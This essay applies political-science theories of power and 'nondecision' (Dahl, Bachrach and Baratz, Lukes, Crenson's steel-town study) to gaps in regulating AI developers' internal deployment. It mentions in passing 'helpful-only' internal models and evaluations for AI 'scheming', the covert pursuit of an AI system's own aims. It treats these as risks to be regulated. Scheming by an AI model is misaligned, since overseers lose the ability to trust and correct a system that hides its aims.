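# Regulatory silence in AI governance as an exercise of power

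## Power that keeps questions from being decided

Regulatory silence is a working term for the absence of a binding rule, standard or enforceable duty on an activity that a public body could plausibly regulate. The term applies whatever the cause. Lawmakers may leave an AI activity unregulated because they have not noticed it, lack the staff or knowledge to write a sound rule, or think a rule would do more harm than good. They may also do so because someone who benefits from the lack of a rule has kept the question from reaching them. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to recognise power exercised by keeping questions from being decided, and most of the concepts for studying it come from their debate over who ran American cities.

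Internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, is a regulatory gap whose cause is hard to determine. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025), and a company may never release a system at all. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change a company's code, start training runs and work with other AI systems.

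Existing law partly covers internal deployment. Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks: the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Both state laws explicitly mention internal use. Developers must submit quarterly summaries of it and report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. Neither state law provides for independent verification. The authorities receive a summary of the risks without the underlying test data, and they have to take it on trust. The missing rule is therefore a specific one, a duty to let an outside body check what a developer runs internally.

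The companies gain from the absence of that duty, but this is weak evidence that the absence is an exercise of power, and Kwon and Casper offer a largely innocent explanation. AI rules inherited assumptions from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that danger comes from outside use, and that duties attach when a product enters the market. A legislator who copies that template will miss internal systems even if nobody asked for them to be left out. The two researchers also discuss problems of measurement, company incentives and access to information, and they hope that future policy choices will come about "deliberately rather than incidentally". To attribute the gap to power, one would have to identify people whose interests it harms, find an act or arrangement that kept the matter from being decided, and have grounds for thinking that officials would otherwise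 have acted. Comparing legal texts can establish that the gap exists, but not that any of these conditions is met.

### What counts as silence

The plainest form of regulatory silence is the absence of a dedicated rule. In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular kinds of arms, failed at their review conference to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome and renewed its call for such rules.

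An exemption leaves some activities unregulated in a field the law otherwise covers. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo treats both as possible grounds for keeping internal deployment outside the Act. Kwon and Casper read Article 2(6) narrowly. Its scope depends largely on the meaning of "sole purpose", because a company that uses a model to design its successor can say it is doing research, though it is also running its business.

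A law's definitions can have the same effect as an exemption. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biological model trained on proteins, belongs in the class of models on which the EU AI Act places extra safety and security duties. If the argument is right, a rule already exists and the open question is whether anyone applies it; if it is wrong, the silence lies in the Act's scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, but this figure measures developers' practice and does not establish what the law requires of them.

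Legislatures can also adopt a rule but delay when it takes effect. The EU passed the AI Act in June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Such phase-ins are ordinary, but they deserve more suspicion when the start date changes or depends on work that someone else has yet to finish.

Finally, a law may impose a duty that no authority enforces. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 does not define the trigger word "extensively" or set up a register of the developers it covers. These gaps would make the law difficult to enforce, but they are not evidence that California has failed to enforce it.

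Silence differs from deregulation, which is the removal of a rule already in force. Deregulation can result in silence, but it is an official act with a date and an author, whereas silence can exist without any event. Silence also differs from regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's, because a captured agency may still write many rules.

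Regulatory gaps often arise at first because technology outruns law, but this explains less once lawmakers have looked directly at an activity. The federal bill in Kwon and Casper's comparison would have evaluators test for loss of control and for "scheming", roughly an AI system's covert pursuit of its own aims. Kwon and Casper regard these as risks typical of internal use, yet the bill's enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally. The drafters evidently knew of the danger. They may have followed the habits of product law, or doubted that enforcement could work, because officials would need to know which companies to investigate before they could ask for anything.

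Where general law already covers a harm, the absence of an AI statute does not amount to silence about that harm. Snow (2026), in *Nobody is governing AI*, lists hiring, tutoring, power grids and weapons targeting among the things that AI now does. The title goes too far for hiring, at least, because an employer who rejects applicants for their race breaks discrimination law in many countries, with or without software. Product liability and consumer protection law likewise apply to many AI products that no AI statute mentions. The American judge Frank Easterbrook gave the best-known defence of relying on general law, arguing that a special law for a new technology makes no more sense than a "law of the horse". Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, answer that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks demand rules specific to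 the technology. Their answer seems strongest for systems that never leave their maker, because a product-liability claim needs a product in somebody's hands and a consumer complaint needs a consumer, and such systems usually have neither.

### Three views of power

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small group commanded the major institutions of American society, and that its failures to decide often mattered more than its decisions. Three years earlier, Floyd Hunter had made a similar case about a single city, where he argued that leading men used their influence to keep down public discussion of anything they didn't approve of. In 1958, as Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power*, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl found it astounding that neither author had tested the claim on specific decisions. Dahl wrote that a proper test would require defining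 the supposed elite, taking a fair sample of key decisions on which its preferences conflicted with those of other groups, and seeing whether it regularly prevailed.

By Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he applied his method to three areas in New Haven, Connecticut: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For every decision he recorded who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed another's proposal and who had proposed something that failed, and then he counted successes. Different people prevailed in different areas, and he found no single ruling group. By his criteria New Haven had 231 "social notables" and 238 "economic notables", but only 24 people belonged to both groups. Wolfinger used that figure in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) against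 those who spoke of one elite.

An advantage of Dahl's method is that other people can check the result. A study of SB 53 using this method would list who asked for the duties on internal use, who tried to weaken them and who got their way. It would have little to report about duties that nobody proposed. Dahl held that a political issue hardly exists until it commands the attention of a significant part of the politically active class, so his sample includes only issues that already have that attention.

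Two other American political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, raised this objection in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They agreed that A exercises power by taking part in decisions that affect B, but argued that A also exercises power by reinforcing values and institutional practices that confine public debate to matters harmless to A. They took the idea from E. E. Schattschneider, who had written in 1960 that "organization is the mobilization of bias", meaning that any set of values, rules and procedures favours some issues and groups over others. Bachrach and Baratz later wrote that the favoured group is usually a minority, though it can be a majority.

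*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making", and illustrates it with a study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had basic grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts. The grievances therefore never came up for a decision. The administrators were acting on anticipated reactions, which means that people adjust their conduct to what they expect a powerful actor to do, even if that actor does nothing. The same mechanism can also work against those in office. Wolfinger observed that when a civic club in Springdale gathered enough support for a measure, the village board gave way for fear of facing rival candidates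 at the next election.

Bachrach and Baratz say A has power over B in the strict sense only when their values conflict and B complies for fear of losing something B values more than what defiance would bring. In their example, a sentry orders a man to halt or be shot. If the man stops because he is himself a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the threat made no difference, and the relation is one of authority. A statute that leaves internal deployment of AI unregulated looks the same from outside whether legislators yielded to authority or to power. They yielded to authority if they found a company's arguments reasonable, and to power if they feared the company would move its offices elsewhere.

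Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, thought that this second view still conceded too much to Dahl. In the first edition of his book, in 1974, he argued that Bachrach and Baratz looked for power only where an observer could detect a conflict, and assumed a genuine consensus where they could find no grievance. He thought the most effective use of power is to prevent grievances from forming, by shaping what people perceive and want until they see the existing order as natural, unchangeable or good. He therefore held that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's interests", even if B doesn't object or notice.

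This wider reach requires somebody to say what B's real interests are when B says otherwise. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, had warned in 1963 that an analyst with this licence can dismiss any disagreement from the people under study as false consciousness. Lukes replied that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. That is a fair answer in principle, but testing those hypotheses is difficult in practice. In 2005 Lukes also corrected his 1974 definition, which covered only domination and treated each party as having a single set of interests. He now argued that power is a capacity its holder may never need to exercise, that a powerful actor can advance other people's interests as well as harm them, and that people have many interests that conflict. For example, a member of the public may want internal AI systems to speed up medical research and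 also want somebody to check those systems.

Lukes compared the three views by what each treats as a conflict and as an interest. The final column applies them to internal deployment.

| View | Conflict | Interests | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional: who prevails in open decisions | Open disagreement over an issue | Policy preferences that people reveal by taking part in politics | Proposals, amendments and lobbying on the state laws |
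| Two-dimensional: which issues stay off the agenda | Open or covert conflict that an observer can detect | Policy preferences, and grievances that never entered the political system | Employees, researchers or officials who had concerns and saw no point in raising them |
| Three-dimensional: what people want or notice | Observable conflict, and latent conflict with the real interests of those left out | Stated preferences, and real interests that people may not recognise | How lawmakers and the public came to regard internal use as a company's own business, if they do |

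Each row requires more evidence than the one before. Votes and amendments are on record, and a patient interviewer can find a suppressed grievance. To show that someone would have had a grievance under other conditions, a researcher must compare that person with people who lived under those conditions. Matthew Crenson attempted such a comparison in his 1971 study of air pollution.

### Two meanings of "nondecision"

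The word "nondecision" can mislead because Bachrach and Baratz, who coined it, changed its meaning. In 1963 they wrote that a nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and instruments of force prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They expressly distinguished this from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide". The Springdale administrators decided to keep quiet about their complaint, but nobody else decided anything about it.

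Their book *Power and Poverty* (1970) reversed this position by defining a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a latent or manifest challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Critics had by then objected that nobody can observe a non-event, and the new definition made the nondecision an event. In the passage Lukes quotes from the book, the powerful can suffocate a demand for change before anyone voices it, keep it covert, kill it before it reaches the body that could decide, or destroy it while officials are carrying out a policy. This wider definition would thus cover a rule that a legislature passes and an agency then leaves unenforced.

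Wolfinger thought the concept of a nondecision had become "so protean as to lose all utility", because any win by a decision-maker now counted as one. He cited examples from the book's own research in Baltimore, where the nondecisions included conservative appointments to municipal boards, liberal majorities on municipal task forces, and even a business association's warm support for racial integration. That support was classed as a nondecision on the ground that it divided middle-class from militant Black residents.

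Wolfinger was right on this point, so "nondecision" here keeps its 1963 meaning, which is keeping a grievance from becoming an issue that a public body decides. By that definition, a governor's veto of an AI bill is a decision, and so is an exemption that a legislature knowingly writes into a statute. The failed mandate on autonomous weapons is not a nondecision either, because the demand for a treaty had reached the conference and states dealt with it there. All of these can result in regulatory silence, and all may be exercises of power, but Dahl's method is usually enough to study them because the parties have taken positions and one side has got its way. Under the 1970 meaning, a writer could present any such open defeat as evidence of hidden power.

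An exemption can contain a nondecision. Suppose that legislators debate a research exemption only as a question of scientific freedom, and that people worried about internal deployment stay away because they don't expect to be heard. The legislature has then decided something about science, but the worry about internal deployment never became an issue. A researcher could not learn this from the text of the exemption, and would have to find the people with the worry and establish why they stayed away. Bachrach and Baratz made much the same point in 1963 when they argued that a nondecision is invisible, but that researchers can observe both the latent issue and the bias that keeps it from being raised.

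An issue can also move from one category to the other. Bachrach and Baratz expected that when a submerged grievance surfaces, its opponents will openly and consciously use the existing rules and values against it, and ordinary decision-making will take over. Their example was the demands of Black Americans in the South. Internal deployment moved in this way in California and New York in 2025, when both states passed laws that address it. An explanation of why those laws lack independent verification should start with a search of the legislative record for a proposal that was defeated. If nobody proposed it, the next step is to find out whether anybody wanted to.

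## Telling power from neglect

California's and New York's AI laws omit countless requirements besides independent verification. Neither makes AI laboratories close on Sundays, for example, and nobody takes that as a sign of hidden power. A researcher who tries to explain a missing rule has already picked one absence among many, and Dahl's allies thought that this choice undermined this whole kind of research. Nelson Polsby wrote in 1963 that for every event there must be "an infinity of alternatives", and asked which of them a researcher should count as significant. In the passage, which Lukes quotes at length, Polsby was willing to count outcomes that many people in a community wanted but failed to get. He thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of finding these outcomes if people pursued them openly. He would not count outcomes that an outsider selects without regard to what the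 residents want or do, because that selection is likely to prejudice the results.

Wolfinger described the difficulty as a dilemma, which Lukes also reports. Suppose a researcher has a theory of how people with certain interests behave when left to themselves, and the people studied behave differently. Either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. For example, a researcher might believe that voters who understood internal deployment would demand outside checks on it. If informed voters make no such demand, companies may have discouraged them, or the voters may care less about it than the researcher does. Asking them might not help. Wolfinger pointed out that Bachrach and Baratz themselves expected little from direct questions, since the people involved may be unaware of what happened, want to hide it or be preoccupied with their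 defeat.

Lukes answered that the difficulty of showing an exercise of power doesn't prove that none occurred. That is correct, but it doesn't justify assuming that power was exercised.

A partial answer to Polsby's question came much later from comparative politics. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, borrow the "possibility principle", which James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed for choosing cases in which something did not happen. The researcher discards extreme and unprecedented options and keeps those that the body could realistically have taken. If a government lets social benefits fall behind inflation, its failure to raise them in line with prices is a relevant absence, but its failure to abolish all benefits overnight is not. McConnell and ’t Hart therefore define policy inaction as a body's non-intervention on a matter within its reach when other plausible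 interventions existed. They interpret "within its reach" broadly. For example, a government with no legal power to stop a citizen's extradition may still face strong public pressure to try, and it could at least use diplomatic channels.

Sunday closing fails this test, but independent verification of internal AI systems passes, because two states have already imposed lighter duties on internal use. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) uses a similar criterion. A failure to act can count as an exercise of power only if the action was feasible and others could hold the actor responsible for not taking it.

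If a powerful industry has made an option look absurd, a researcher who considers only options that look realistic will exclude the very case that Lukes's third view of power describes. It helps to judge what is realistic by practice in other places and industries, as well as by what local politicians find thinkable. Outside auditors check company accounts in many countries, so outside checks on a company's internal conduct have precedent, whatever a particular legislature thinks of them.

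After choosing a relevant absence, a researcher still has to decide what kind of cause to look for. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control with the mobilization of bias. In covert control, somebody blocks a particular challenge. Bias in rules and procedures may work against anyone, including the people in office. Debnam noticed that the 1970 definition of a nondecision excludes that possibility because it covers only challenges to the decision-makers' own values or interests. A lobbyist who quietly persuades a committee chair to leave internal AI systems out of a bill exercises covert control. A habit of modeling AI laws on product laws can leave out the same systems without anyone directing it, and the text of the bill might be identical in both cases.

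In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that Debnam contradicted himself by claiming both that the analysis of decisions can detect such acts and that the acts are non-events nobody can observe. Even if they were right, the distinction between control and bias still holds, and anyone who wants to assign responsibility for a gap needs it. They also suspected that their own idea of an interest, which depended on what people themselves felt, was too narrow for cases in which nobody dissents, and they credited Lukes and Matthew Crenson with pointing out the error.

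### Gary and East Chicago

Wolfinger complained in 1971 that nobody, including the inventors of the concept, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. In a footnote, he mentioned Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing places might reveal what had failed to happen in one of them. Crenson's book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, published the same year, used such comparisons to investigate why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the population's social make-up could fully account for the differences between cities, and then, as Lukes recounts, he studied two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana.

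East Chicago and Gary were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed an ordinance to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the town had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation.

Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation was enough to keep air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for a long time. People did not raise it because they expected the company to object, a case of anticipated reactions. Activists later did raise it, but for some years they got nowhere. One of them recalled that the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing "one way or the other". The activist wished there had been a fight, because it might have led to something. The issue finally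 emerged largely because state or federal authorities threatened to step in, and Crenson found that even then the company influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action on it.

Only the early years in Gary clearly count as a nondecision under the 1963 definition. Once activists were pressing for an ordinance, the grievance had at least begun to become an issue, and a researcher could study it using Dahl's method.

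To see whether the explanation held elsewhere, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. A strong party organisation generally reduced the issue's chances too, because party machines rely on handing out benefits to particular people, and clean air benefits everybody. Where industry had a strong reputation for power, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party would want to bargain for influence with industry. Dirty air also tended to get little attention where business development was a local concern, which contradicts the pluralist assumption that issues rise and fall independently.

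Crenson thought that pollution control had a built-in political disadvantage because its costs fall on a few firms while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. A duty to let outsiders inspect internal AI systems would distribute costs and benefits in a similar way, so there is reason to expect weak public demand for it even if no company works against it.

Gary and East Chicago differed in both their companies and their parties, so a researcher cannot tell from this pair alone which difference mattered. Crenson's 51-city comparison helps, but it relies on what leaders said, and leaders in a town where nobody complains about smoke might infer from the silence that industry is powerful. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but thought that such a survey reduced the cities to "statistical artifacts" and obscured the communities whose power relations were in dispute. Debnam also held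 that a community's inaction concerns power only if someone can show it was intentional, a condition that U.S. Steel's conduct in the early years might not meet.

The political theorist Keith Dowding explained the difference between the two towns mostly without appealing to U.S. Steel's power. Everyone breathes the same air, so each resident can leave the campaigning to others, and large groups often fail to organise for that reason. East Chicago overcame this problem early because of an unusual official in the city attorney's office, who could have earned far more in private practice. Gary overcame it later, when a persistent campaigner with a respiratory disease took up the cause. Lukes and Haglund object to this kind of explanation in general. They accept that groups have trouble organising, but argue that powerful actors can cause or worsen this difficulty, and point to American employers,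 who have great leeway to punish workers for forming unions. Dowding may well be right about the timing in Gary, but chance personalities are a poor explanation of the pattern across 51 cities, unless energetic officials tend to avoid towns where industry has a strong reputation.

Pollution may also have kept people quiet. *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S.* (Hunnicutt and Henderson, 2023) found that dirty air reduces political participation because it threatens people's health and makes it harder to act together. This could help explain why polluted towns are slow to act, but not why one of two equally polluted towns acted thirteen years later than the other.

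The hardest question about Gary is whether its residents could have had cleaner air without higher unemployment, as Lukes's reading assumes. If they believed they could not, they may have weighed their wages against their health and chosen to say nothing. That belief could have been rational. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same industrial area, who said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman and mention that "we could move this operation", and the rules would go unenforced. Weigand was describing the obstacles to dealing with a smelting plant owned by another company, Federated Metals, so his remark is not evidence about U.S. Steel. But it does show that the threat officials in this region anticipated was sometimes actually made, by telephone, and researchers can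 look for evidence of such calls.

### Counterfactual and mechanism

Lukes drew on Crenson's book to set out what anyone who alleges an exercise of power has to show. Saying that A exercised power over B implies a counterfactual claim about what B would have thought or done had A's power not operated. If A and B openly wanted different things and A prevailed, it is reasonable to assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Where nobody openly disagrees, the researcher needs other grounds for expecting B to have acted differently. The researcher also has to specify the mechanism by which A prevented B from doing so. Lukes thought that Crenson had met both requirements, but granted that a fuller explanation of Gary would include other institutional and ideological factors.

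Gary was a favourable case, as Lukes acknowledged. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, it is plausible that informed residents would have chosen cleaner air, and similar people in neighbouring East Chicago had made that choice. AI policy is a harder case. People disagree about whether internal deployment harms anyone, many have never heard of it, and California and New York both passed laws without independent verification, so neither provides the contrast that East Chicago did. Showing that silence reflects power also requires separate evidence that people with concerns would have raised them and that officials would then have adopted a rule.

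Where no comparison is available, Lukes suggested observing how people behave when those in power loosen their control or a way out appears. One of his examples was how Czechs reacted in 1968, when the communist regime briefly loosened its hold. Another was India, where middle-ranking castes had often adopted Brahmin customs to raise their standing, although this was forbidden in theory, and many Untouchables had converted to religions that preached equality. This behavior suggested that the lower castes did not accept their rank, contrary to what many outsiders assumed. For AI, comparable evidence might be what employees report after leaving a company, or what legislators propose once a firm that their district depended on has moved away. Lukes conceded that such evidence is always indirect and never conclusive.

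The mechanism raises its own problems when it consists of inaction. Lukes called the suppression of an issue through inaction a "double non-event", because a company's failure to act causes a town's failure to discuss the issue. Researchers can still study this link if acting would have had definite consequences. In Gary, for example, a public refusal by U.S. Steel would have given the activists an opponent and the newspapers a story.

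Lukes also allowed that people can exercise power without knowing it, if they could have found out what effects they were having. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine is responsible even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise power over their customers' lives before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this reasoning, a legislature that never asks how developers use their own systems cannot use ignorance as an excuse if it could easily have asked. Its neglect would then begin to count as an exercise of power over the people it left unprotected. The actor must also have been able to act differently. Lukes held that no one exercised power if the structure of society fixed the result whatever anyone did.

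Missing rules often have several causes at once, which complicates the counterfactual. Suppose a developer warns that it will leave California if the state requires outside inspection, and legislators drop the idea. The warning alone would have been enough to make them drop it, but so would the state's lack of qualified inspectors. They would have dropped the idea even if the developer had kept quiet, so by a simple "but for" test the warning made no difference. By the same test, the lack of inspectors made no difference either, which leaves the outcome with no cause.

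Lukes avoided this by separating two senses of exercising power. A exercises effective power if A's conduct makes a difference to the result, and operative power if A's conduct suffices for the result but something else suffices as well. The developer in the example exercised operative power. To establish this, the researcher has to ask what would have happened without the developer's warning and also without the other sufficient cause.

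The distinction matters in practice. A reformer who trains inspectors will find that the rule still doesn't pass, because the developer's warning is now the only thing stopping it. A researcher can use the same sequence as a test, waiting for one suspected cause to disappear and seeing whether the silence continues. But operative power is easy to allege, and Lukes set aside how to identify it as "a whole issue in itself". The minimum evidence should be that the pressure reached the people who made the choice, or that they took it into account. If legislators never thought of inspection, the developer may have had the capacity to stop it but did not use that capacity.

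### Five types of inaction

Regulatory silence can have causes other than power and neglect. McConnell and ’t Hart sort policy inaction into five types by what drives it. The examples of calculated, ideological and reluctant inaction in the table below are hypothetical.

| Type | Why the body does nothing | AI illustration | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | It decides not to act, or not yet | A committee holds back an inspection duty until developers have filed a year of summaries | Possible, if the delay serves to keep critics from a hearing |
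| Ideological | Its convictions rule the action out | A minister believes that what a company runs on its own computers is its own affair | Possible, if the minister could protect people and leaves them exposed |
| Imposed | Powerful actors or institutions will not support the action | States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons cannot get the others to agree to a mandate | Yes, on the part of those who block it |
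| Reluctant | It lacks the tools or resources | An agency may inspect AI systems but has nobody who can test them | None by the agency, though someone may have withheld the means |
| Inadvertent | Limited attention or blind spots keep the action out of sight | Drafters copy product law and overlook systems that never leave their developer | Usually none |

The types describe the motives of the body that fails to act, but someone else may hold the power. In imposed inaction, another party exercises power over the inactive body. An agency that lacks experts has an innocent reason for not acting, but the legislature that sets its budget may have wanted the shortage. Finding out would require checking whether the agency asked for money, who refused it and what reasons they gave.

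Whether calculated and ideological inaction involve power depends partly on the definition. In Bachrach and Baratz's strict sense, power requires someone to comply for fear of a loss, and a government that declines to regulate out of conviction has threatened no one. Lukes and Haglund use a wider sense. They say the United States displayed power when it refused, under George W. Bush, to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, because resisting a demand to act takes strength. On their view, the minister in the table exercises power over anyone harmed by an unregulated system. That seems reasonable if the minister had the authority to act, knew of the danger and had a workable remedy. Even then, it does not follow that the minister was insincere or that a company prompted the decision.

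Real cases seldom fit a single type. McConnell and ’t Hart give the example of a reform that a powerful lobby blocks. The government's inaction looks reluctant, but it is also intentional, because giving way was the easiest option. They warn that the motives behind inaction are often disputed, and they want studies of inaction to be "even-handed" and not to assume in advance that an elite is in control.

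Inadvertent inaction can also last for years despite repeated warnings. *Overlooking the obvious?* (Van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) examines the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly reclaimed thousands of euros from financially vulnerable families. Junior officials had long noticed problems with how the authority detected fraud, but those at the top did not act. The paper attributes this to the organisation's design. Officials absorbed its formal goals and judged information by them, specialised units saw only their own part, and each layer of the hierarchy weakened the warnings as they moved up. Rigid divisions of responsibility also let people treat the problem as someone else's.

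Van der Heijden and Kuipers want to shift the explanation away from deliberate political choice, and they argue this well for the Dutch case. But they also describe organisational structures as past political choices that have become fixed as roles and goals. Someone once decided what the authority should look for, and that decision may have been an exercise of power even if the authority's later failure to notice problems was not. The same could be true of an AI agency. If its founding statute requires it to promote innovation and barely mentions safety, its officials may overlook warnings in good faith, and the place to look for power is the argument over the statute.

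### When waiting is justified

McConnell and ’t Hart see no reason to assume that action is better than inaction. Decision-makers may need more evidence, or an issue may not have matured enough for them to handle it well. No government can give every issue its full attention, so deferring some is part of governing. Researchers have also long advised governments in a crisis to avoid knee-jerk responses.

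The argument for waiting has some force in the case of AI. If officials don't know whether an activity causes harm, they can't tell what a rule should prohibit or how to measure compliance. A rule they adopt too early can also be hard to correct, because companies build their procedures around it, other jurisdictions copy its definitions, and the legislature has to find time to reopen a subject it thought was settled. Early rules can therefore cause regulatory silence themselves. The product-law template that Kwon and Casper blame for the gap on internal deployment may be an example.

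Whether it is better to wait or to regulate now depends on the expected loss from each. Suppose that a year of study will settle whether some AI activity is harmful, and that a rule adopted now would prevent all of the harm. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is harmful, *H* the harm it would do in that year, *C* the cost of complying with the rule for the year, and *K* the cost of undoing the rule if it proves unnecessary. The expected loss is *pH* from waiting and *C* + (1 − *p*)*K* from acting now. If *p* = 0.2, *H* = 50, *C* = 4 and *K* = 10, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 12 from acting now, so it is better to wait.

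Now suppose that delay makes the rule harder to adopt, because companies will by then have invested in their existing practices and will resist changing them. If this adds 20 to the loss when the harm proves real, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (50 + 20) = 14, and it is better to act now. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case for waiting assumes both that the year will produce the needed knowledge and that acting will still be practical afterwards. The first assumption is doubtful for internal AI systems, since outsiders learn little about them unless developers have to report. An official who wants to wait for evidence therefore has a good reason to support a reporting duty in the meantime. The case for waiting is weaker still if the harm is irreversible, because no later rule could undo it.

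These assumptions also suggest how to tell justified waiting from a pretext. Someone who is waiting for evidence can usually specify what evidence would be enough, and will spend money or political effort to get it. A legislature that postpones an inspection duty but funds research on how to inspect AI systems appears sincere. If it rejects both the research and a reporting requirement, it is not learning anything from the delay.

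How officials respond when the evidence arrives is even more revealing. If a legislature said in 2025 that it needed incident data, received the data and then found a new reason to hold off, the lack of data probably wasn't its real reason for waiting. A worry about premature rules is more credible if it appears in an official's notes before any company has objected than if it appears the week after, in a company's wording. Whether officials apply the same caution elsewhere is also evidence. Uncertainty about AI is a reason to hesitate both before regulating it and before forbidding others to, so an official who cites it only against regulating has some other motive.

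Each of these signs can mislead. Legislatures miss their own deadlines for ordinary reasons such as elections and crowded calendars, and an official may borrow a company's wording because it is clear. McConnell and ’t Hart add that necessary inaction is usually easier to tell from pathological inaction with hindsight, so a fair judgment has to rest on what officials knew when they chose to wait. An official can also have a sound reason for waiting and be afraid of a company, with either enough to cause the delay. The company's power is then operative in Lukes's sense, but its effect may not be visible until the sound reason no longer applies.

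## How framing narrows the list of AI problems

Officials can decide to delay action only on problems that reach them, and many harms never do. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think the government should do something about. For a harm to reach a legislature's agenda, somebody has to notice it, name it, hold someone responsible for it and propose a solution that officials could adopt. In 1980 the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described a similar sequence, in which people name an injury, blame somebody and claim a remedy. The way people frame a harm, meaning the aspects they stress and leave out, can block its path to the agenda at any of these steps.

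### From harm to agenda item

Specialists may fail to notice a harm, or may leave it to others. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences for keywords related to different risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. The search found no papers on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, and two on addiction. A keyword search misses papers that use other words. The neglect is among the people who build and test AI systems; Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that academics and journalists elsewhere have discussed both harms at length.

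One of several suggested causes is that companies give priority to risks the law already covers, because ignoring those could bring fines. A risk without a rule then gets less research, which leaves advocates of a rule with less evidence. Regulatory silence can therefore perpetuate itself without anyone wanting it to.

A harm also needs a name that people recognise. A job applicant rejected by software may blame bad luck, and only someone who compares many applicants can call the rejection discrimination. Some names play down the harm. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, objects to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, because it makes these errors sound like rare flukes when they are a normal product of the technology.

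Responsibility is hard to assign when several companies contribute to a system and each can blame another. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, add that when AI systems take over safety testing from people, it becomes less clear who is liable for a failure. Even without these obstacles, a harm can go unaddressed for lack of a workable solution. For example, officials may agree that hiring software should be fair but have no agreed measure of fairness to write into a rule.

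### Agenda denial

Any of these failures can happen on its own, but opponents of an issue can also cause them. Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross, two American political scientists, called this agenda denial in *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), and ranked the tactics by how demanding they are for the opponents. The least demanding is to ignore the issue, which officials or companies can do by declining to acknowledge it or by treating every case as an isolated incident. If the issue persists, they can dispute the facts, redefine the problem as something less threatening or discredit the people who raise it. They can also placate those people with a committee or a symbolic gesture. Threats and force are the most demanding tactics.

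Privacy is an example of redefinition. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual control at more than fifteen hearings of one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. If privacy means choosing what to disclose, a company can provide it with a consent button, and nobody needs to ask whether the company should collect so much data.

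A label can be enough to discredit critics. Leach also retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which an organisation of Californian farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a mechanical tomato harvester. The machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Many people dismissed its opponents as enemies of technology, and their losses were never properly considered.

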